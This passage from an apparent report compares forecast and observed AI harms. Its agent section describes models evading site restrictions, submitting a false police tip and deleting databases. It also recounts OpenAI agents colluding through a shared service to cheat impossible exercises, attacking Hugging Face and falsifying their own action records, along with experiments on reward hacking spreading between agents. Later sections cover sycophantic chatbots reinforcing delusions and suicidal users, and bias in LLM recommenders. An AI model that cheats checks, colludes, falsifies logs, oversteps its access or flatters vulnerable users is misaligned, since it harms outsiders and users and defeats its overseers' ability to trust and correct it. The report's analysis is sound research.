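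Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days later, and the delay angered the police, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*.

The damage was slight only because a spam filter worked. The harm was easy to foresee, because many web pages contain forms, and a model that performs tasks on random pages will sooner or later submit one. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS also fit that description.

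### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case involved OpenAI, and California later sued the company over it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve.

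Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for other agents through the shared service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Within hours the group could produce the right answer to any exercise without solving it. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained each answer, though METR understands that it did not. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

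The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring software, but human investigators rely on the same records.

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

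METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which mostly restricted them to events up to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also had to use AI models to read most of the transcripts, and the models sometimes understated bad behaviour. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the investigation could not establish everything that happened before or afterwards.

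### Cheating that spreads

Agents that learn from one another's work can also pick up one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass several tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

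Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each member's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, particularly if they came before the system had accepted a cheat.

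The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Vaid discusses two possible explanations for these results. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or the cheat may simply show them how to pass a test that correct code cannot pass. Changing only the label from "rejected" to "accepted" increased copying, which supports the first explanation, but most agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which supports the second. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat, though another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than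 a competing OpenAI model.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread similarly among agents without planting a cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents working on mathematical problems with a shared library of accepted proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to fool the checker, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. About 24% of the agents objected, according to tbreak, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

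Every task in Vaid's experiments had a faulty test, so the percentages do not predict how often agents cheat in real work. It is also unclear how much of the Hugging Face attack was due to imitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have done more to organise agents that were already misbehaving than to corrupt honest ones.

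### What one agent could have revealed

Most of these harms were foreseeable from the behaviour of a single agent. An agent needs only a goal, an obstacle and too much access to delete a database, send the police a false tip or break into the wrong company's computers. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes an expert who says nobody should be surprised when an agent free to choose its methods goes beyond what people intended. The expert was speaking after the incidents, but Amodei and colleagues had said much the same ten years earlier.

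OpenAI had seen similar behavior on a smaller scale before the Hugging Face attack. In September 2024, it reported that its model o1 had been given a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. OpenAI could have predicted from this one case that agents given impossible exercises would look for weaknesses in the test environment.

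It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would divide up the work. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that before she joined METR's investigation, she wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She had not expected the agents to communicate so much, or any of them to risk failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Six months earlier, the typical published example of reward hacking was a single agent that altered a test or found an answer file.

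*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, had warned in general terms of collusion between agents, harmful behaviour that spreads through networks, and groups with abilities or goals that no member has alone. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wrote that people had long predicted this kind of ruthless behaviour, but admitted to not having forecast the details accurately.

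However, nobody needed to foresee those details to prevent the attack. If OpenAI had kept the agents properly isolated, their ability to cooperate would not have mattered. A tester could have found the weakness by checking whether two agents could exchange a message, without imagining what 1,200 agents would do with that ability.

### What the companies changed

Replit began separating the development database from the live one, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway added guardrails and extended a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. Both companies adopted limits that work whatever the model does, which makes these limits more dependable than adding instructions to its prompt.

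*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests.

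OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and isolates models more strictly during tests. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether different wording would have helped.

Most of these measures are old. Programmers were separating test systems from live ones long before language models existed, and in 2021 OpenAI's researchers isolated Codex's programs. The companies knew about the precautions but applied them incompletely or did not check that they worked.

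Several of these harms occurred during testing, before the product's release. For those, the last column of the table describes what the company had done before the harm.

| Harm | Earliest forecast found | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Likelihood or scale estimated? | Acted on before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted live data | Amodei and colleagues, 2016, on side effects; OWASP, 2023, on excessive agency | Yes | Yes | Only in artificial tests | Partly: instructions and optional approvals, with few firm limits |
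| Unwanted actions on outsiders' websites and computers | Amodei and colleagues, 2016; OWASP, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly: Anthropic counted evaded restrictions | Partly: some tests had isolation that failed, others had live internet access |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | Amodei and colleagues, 2016, on reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Only in tests | Partly: OpenAI says it had fixed most of the cheats it saw |
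| A coordinated attack by many agents | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Only in general terms | Partly | No | Partly: OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but left them a shared service |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Hammond and colleagues, 2025, on networks | Only in general terms | Partly | Not until experiments in 2026 | No known action |

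## Assistants and companions: harms expected and harms observed

A text-only assistant or companion can do harm only through the person who reads its output. Computer scientists noticed decades ago how strongly people can react to such text. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its staff had described one of the worst possible results, a chatbot encouraging suicide.

### Early warnings

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Some users confided in it even though they knew it was a program. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that even brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

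Weidinger and colleagues explained in 2021 how such harm might come about. People are used to fluent language coming from other people, so they may assume that a fluent chatbot also has empathy and sound judgement, even if they know it is a machine. In an invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the model replies that it is a qualified therapist. The researchers also noted that online video recommenders can encourage excessive use, and suggested that chatbots might do the same and lower users' well-being.

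"Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" (2022) labelled the danger of human-like systems "anticipated", although a small demonstration had already shown it. In October 2020 the French health technology company Nabla tried GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. When a tester posing as a patient asked whether they should kill themselves, the model answered, "I think you should."

In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues gave "encouraging suicide in a therapy setting" as an example of direct harm, which they put in the same top severity category as death. They also mentioned a model that affirms "violent pathological behavior", but published no likelihood for either harm.

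### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers knew about it well before 2025. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people rating answers for training sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, which is a likely cause of sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

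On 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

Post-training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that are rated highly. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

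The company then ran its usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No warning about sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and amount of use | Users seemed to like the update |
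| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and company researchers were studying emotional reliance, but neither subject was part of the release process. OpenAI released the update because the users approved of it, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

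According to OpenAI, the updated model complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it checked whether users were pleased, and training had already rewarded the model for pleasing them. A sycophantic model would therefore do well in the trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

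OpenAI also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown a lot over the previous year, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That helps explain the missing test, but it is a weak excuse because OpenAI staff had written about therapy settings three years earlier.

### Deaths and delusions

The withdrawn update can explain only some of the harm attributed to ChatGPT. The emails from users who thought ChatGPT was revealing the secrets of the universe reached OpenAI in March 2025, a month before the update. Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents later sued the company, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update.

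Deaths linked to chatbots had been in the news for two years by then. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after talking about climate change for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. The next widely reported death was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, in February 2024. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of an online community for people with AI partners, cites a teenager's suicide that year after heavy use of Character.AI as a reason to find out which users such companions help and which they harm.

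Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become dependent on a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and that the app had exposed him to sexual conversations. She also alleged that its characters had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. The supposed psychotherapist closely resembles the invented example that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021. The parties settled before a jury could test these claims. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

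According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, when he was 16, and came to confide in it. They allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. If so, the company's systems detected the danger and nobody acted on it.

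OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its protections, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. Even if all of this is true, the parents could still have a case, because a product can give good advice a hundred times and dangerous advice later. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and so failed to block it. It also said it was trying to make its protections work across separate conversations.

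In an amended complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI had earlier stopped telling its models to refuse when users mentioned self-harm and told them to keep talking instead. There was a reasonable argument for such a change, since a model that ends the conversation may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. But the argument depends on the model responding well for as long as the conversation lasts, and OpenAI admits that its models did not always do so.

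Others have made similar claims. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the manic thinking that led to his suicide attempt (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

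The cases of delusion show more clearly how a conversation can go wrong over time. In June 2025 the journalist Kashmir Hill described a Manhattan accountant who survived one such case. He had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it about the theory that reality is a simulation. Over the following days it told him that he was one of a few people meant to wake others from the false world, and advised him to stop taking his medication and see less of other people. Hill's article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which traces the harms of sycophancy and OpenAI's response to them.

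A sycophantic answer to a question about a spreadsheet can do little damage. But if a user proposes a strange idea, the model agrees, and the user returns with a stranger one, each answer makes the next idea seem more reasonable.

### How many people might be affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appeared, but gave only percentages. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the 0.15% who showed signs of suicidal planning would be about 1.2 million people.

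| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would overstate the total, because some people show more than one sign. Because the signs are so rare, a small change in the method can also greatly change the result, even apart from false alarms. The suicide estimate includes only users who gave explicit indications, not those who only hinted.

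Many of these users would be in danger even if they didn't use ChatGPT, since about 5% of adults in US government surveys say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. But the company does control how the model answers them. If 1% of the 1.2 million people got a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

OpenAI used automated graders to test the new version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide, and reported that it behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August. On conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the model presumably does better in ordinary use. The company also wrote the definition of good behaviour, and the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the 27% score was for a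 default model released less than three months earlier, which suggests that a company can overlook many failures until it builds a test for them.

The company had announced other changes the month before. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes stronger protections for teenagers and a plan to send conversations showing acute distress to a model that applied the safety rules more consistently. OpenAI expected to launch as many of these as possible within the year. The changes required no knowledge that OpenAI had lacked in 2022, although the more consistent model was new.

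### Loneliness and dependence

Far more people use chatbots for company than reach a crisis. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general product such as ChatGPT. Only 5% had used one designed for companionship.

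Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite several studies that link AI companions to greater loneliness and others that found relief from it. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed more deeply involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people and had slightly lower well-being. But people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, so correlations like these cannot establish the cause. Experiments can establish it by randomly assigning people to different conditions.

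The trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this only in part. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those using either voice ended up very slightly less lonely than those using text, and those discussing personal topics very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

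Three later trials had better comparisons:

- In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to the companion Replika or played word games for three weeks. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that among the 183 participants the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that the games were more habit-forming.
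- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. A chatbot designed as an ideal friend did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.
- Kirk and colleagues varied how warm a model was, from cold and formal to openly seeking friendship, and had people talk to it every weekday for four weeks. Warmth made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

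Kirk and colleagues did find signs of dependence. The warmer models made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet people found these models only 4 points out of 100 more engaging by the end, down from 11 early on. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The effect was greatest at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level. A company that chooses its models by users' first impressions would therefore tend to choose one that encourages attachment.

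The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and met more people in person. Their reported mood and working time did not change significantly. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

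The participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have influenced their answers. The effect was still present two weeks after the block ended, but only 442 people answered that survey. If the finding holds, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions they used to ask each other, even without acting like a friend. The early forecasts focused on chatbots that seemed human and largely overlooked this possibility.

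### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also comfort people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about dangers, cites an experiment by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In the UBC trial, students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. These results fit the disappointing trials if a conversation helps for an hour or two but does not change how much company a person has the following week. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a companion might do more for isolated elderly adults.

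Some of the benefits may be much larger. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on the students' judgments of their own past, but if even a few were right, the app helped prevent deaths. In a trial that Dartmouth College researchers reported in 2025, people with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, improved much more than those on a waiting list. Staff watched those conversations for signs of danger, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised companion apps. Still, it suggests that refusing all emotional conversations would have been a bad way to prevent the harm.

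### Persuasion

Fears about persuasion mostly concern misuse by companies or political campaigns. Current models are very persuasive in open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people shifted their partners' opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

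The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

However, people in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a specially built assistant for eight weeks. Some had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Others had an ordinary version, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

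The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, although a broader measure showed a very small effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Four in ten people who used the covert version never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did encounter one changed their minds only slightly, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the covert version also rated it more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

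A determined company might have a larger effect, since Velez and colleagues told their model to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. They also measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation, and some of it would probably fade. On this evidence, secretly steering millions of users' politics is much harder than the earlier experiments implied.

The same evidence is less reassuring about private matters, because companion users normally have the long, willing conversations that covert political persuasion lacks. The accountant in Manhattan chose to discuss his theory with a chatbot for hours at a time, while few people choose to spend weeks discussing basic income with one.

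### Imagination or action?

In the table, "before release" means before the April 2025 update for sycophancy and before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 for everything else. The last column gives the most likely main failure, judged from public evidence.

| Harm | Earliest forecast found | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Likelihood or scale estimated? | Acted on before release? | Main failure |
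|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide | Nabla's test, 2020; Khlaaf and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Partly: misplaced trust, but not protections that weaken in long conversations | No; OpenAI first published estimates of users at risk in 2025 | Partly: filters for self-harm content | Action |
| Reinforcing delusions | Weizenbaum, 1976; Khlaaf and colleagues, 2022, on affirming violent behaviour | Only in general terms | Partly | No | No known action | Both |
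| Sycophancy | Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes, by 2023 | Only in tests | Partly: a written rule, but no test before release | Action |
| Emotional dependence | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021; Khlaaf and colleagues, 2022, on addictive behaviour | Yes | Partly | No | No known action | Action |
| Less contact with people because of everyday use | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021, on excessive use | Only in general terms | No | Not until Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | No | Imagination |
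| Covert political persuasion | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021, on nudging and manipulation | Yes | Partly | Not until Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Partly: rules against political campaigning | None so far: the measured effect is small |

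## Recommenders: harms expected and harms observed

A user can read a chatbot's answer and judge it, but cannot judge the posts, jobs or songs that a recommender left out. A recommender may also harm people who do not use it. For example, nothing shows a musician that their songs never reach anyone's playlist. However, companies had run recommenders for more than two decades before adding LLMs, so forecasters had much experience to draw on.

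### How an LLM enters a recommender

Most older recommenders use collaborative filtering, which compares people's histories. If many people who bought a tent also bought a stove, the system offers a stove to the next person who buys a tent. The system uses only these records, so it has little data about a new product or customer, whereas an LLM can use a written description.

Services use LLMs in four main ways. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and names systems at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) describes systems at X and Bluesky.

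| Role of the LLM | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describing items | The model condenses the text about each item into features that another system uses | HLLM at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company |
| Reranking | Other software finds candidates and the model puts them in order | X, which uses its Grok model to rank posts |
| Generating | The model produces the recommended items itself, as titles or codes | OneRec at Kuaishou, a Chinese video service |
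| Advising | The user says what they want and the model suggests items or builds a feed | Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus; Bluesky's feed builder Attie, which runs on Claude |

X's change is probably the most far-reaching. In October 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok would process more than 100 million posts a day, and by November it was ranking both of X's main feeds.

### What older recommenders led people to expect

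Popularity bias means recommending popular items more often than users' tastes justify. Popular items generate more data, so the system recommends them more, which generates still more data. Researchers have repeatedly found this bias in film, music and shopping recommendations.

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser warned that personalised services would narrow what people see. The evidence is mixed. Researchers at Spotify reported in 2020 that people's listening was less varied when it came from recommendations. But a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens found that users who followed its recommendations narrowed their viewing less than those who ignored them.

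The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that YouTube led viewers towards more and more extreme videos. Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who did not already follow extremist channels. YouTube had changed its system in 2019, so Tufekci's warning may have been a false alarm or may have helped prevent the harm.

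Unequal treatment was the expected harm with the strongest evidence. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and aimed them all at the same broad audience. Facebook's software showed the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and the ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female.

Researchers soon asked whether LLMs would repeat these problems. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2023) already listed popularity bias and a newer fault, which is that a model's ranking can depend on the order of the candidates in its input.

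### Popular items

LLMs are trained on far more text about famous films than obscure ones, so one might expect them to favour the famous ones heavily. In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) tested this at Amazon by giving each model a person's viewing history and asking for ten films.

To measure bias, the researchers took the logarithm of the number of ratings each film had received, averaged it over the recommended films, and subtracted the average for the films the person had watched. A score of 0 means the recommendations were as popular as the person's own choices. The hit rate is how often the list included a film that the researchers had held back from the person's history.

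| Recommender | Popularity bias | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| Older method comparing films | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| Older method comparing users | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |

A score of 0.38 means that the recommended films typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the films the person had watched. For the worse of the two older methods, they had 2.6 times as many. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were less biased toward popular films than either older method, but much worse at finding films the person would watch. The comparison was uneven, because the older methods could use everyone's viewing history and the LLMs were given only one person's.

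A service with millions of users would normally train the model on its own data. Wang and colleagues agree that LLMs not trained on recommendation data often show weaker popularity bias than older systems, but cite several studies in which such training made the bias worse. The encouraging result therefore applies better to a chatbot asked for film ideas than to a model that ranks a company's catalogue. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also found that popularity bias persisted.

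Popularity bias also depends on the LLM's role. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) compared three systems on films, books and local businesses. Popularity bias rose in all three domains when an LLM wrote user profiles or invented extra training data for an older system. It stayed level or fell slightly when the LLM chose the items itself, though this may be partly because some of those items did not exist.

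### Narrower recommendations after training

Training can also narrow recommendations without any obvious loss of quality. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM on records of beauty and sports products from Amazon. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using an older recommender to score each suggestion. The LLM learned to make suggestions that scored well.

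Before this second stage, 1,317 different beauty products ranked first on at least one user's list. Afterwards only 837 did, although the hit rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. Across four tests, the number of different products ranked first fell by 36% to 80%.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the score, which they split into two parts:

score for this user and product = the product's average score across users + the difference for this user

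A product with a high average scores well whoever receives it, so the LLM can do well by recommending it to nearly everyone. Only 32 beauty products ever came first when the researchers rewarded only the average part, compared with 1,830 when they removed that part, with a slightly lower hit rate of 8.1%.

This is a form of reward hacking, and as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, an overall measure hid the damage. Hit rates were 9% to 56% lower across the four tests for people whose next choice was a moderately popular product. A company that watched only its average accuracy could easily miss this. Li and colleagues used past records and a very small model, so it isn't clear how often this happens in services people use.

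### Whose posts people see

*Polarization by Default* tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, the researchers gave a model the text of 100 posts and asked for the best ten under one of six instructions, such as choosing the most informative posts or those likely to get the most engagement. They ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and instruction.

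In almost every combination, the models tended to select posts that scored high for polarisation. When the instruction was simply "Rank these posts", the selected posts scored about 0.21 higher than the whole pool on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity depended much more on the instruction. Claude and Gemini selected more toxic posts when asked for engagement and less toxic ones when asked for information.

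The polarisation result needs caution because the score may largely measure whether a post is about the news. The same software produced the polarisation scores and the topic labels, and the two match closely. The average polarisation score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while the share of posts about news and social concerns was 45%, 78% and 82%. A preference for news could still make a feed more political, but it is much weaker evidence of radicalisation than a preference for polarising posts.

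On X, the models also over-represented left-leaning authors by 9 percentage points and under-represented right-leaning ones by 4. But the researchers used two other LLMs to guess each author's politics from profiles and posts.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, removed that weakness. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, politics, race and other characteristics in a survey. Three models again chose ten posts from each hundred. These are the average differences between a group's share of the chosen posts and its share of the rest, when the models saw only the text:

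| Authors | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | +3.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | −2.7 |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |

All three models also under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The disadvantage for right-leaning authors in the first audit did not reappear, so it may have come from the guesses about politics or from that set of posts.

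The models could produce these gaps without information about who wrote a post. They favored news, and 49% of the posts by people aged 65 and over were about news and social concerns, compared with 15% of those by people aged 18 to 24. But content explained only part of the pattern, since the typical demographic association shrank by about a third after the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features.

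Telling the models each author's characteristics changed little once they had the text and engagement data, so hiding authors' identities would not make the ranking neutral. The instruction had a larger effect. People aged 65 and over gained 11.5 points when the task was to find controversial posts and lost 1.7 when it was to find popular ones.

### How a slight preference grows

A difference of a few points can matter because a feed has few places. Suppose 100 posts compete for them, half by older authors and half by younger ones. The two halves are equally good, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The model adds 5 points to every post by an older author because it favors the subjects they write about.

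The cut-off has to be 92.5 to fill ten places. The older authors' scores now run from 5 to 105, so an average of 12.5% of their 50 posts, or 6.25, score above it, compared with 7.5% of the younger authors' posts, or 3.75.

| Places in the feed | Older authors | Younger authors | Older authors' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
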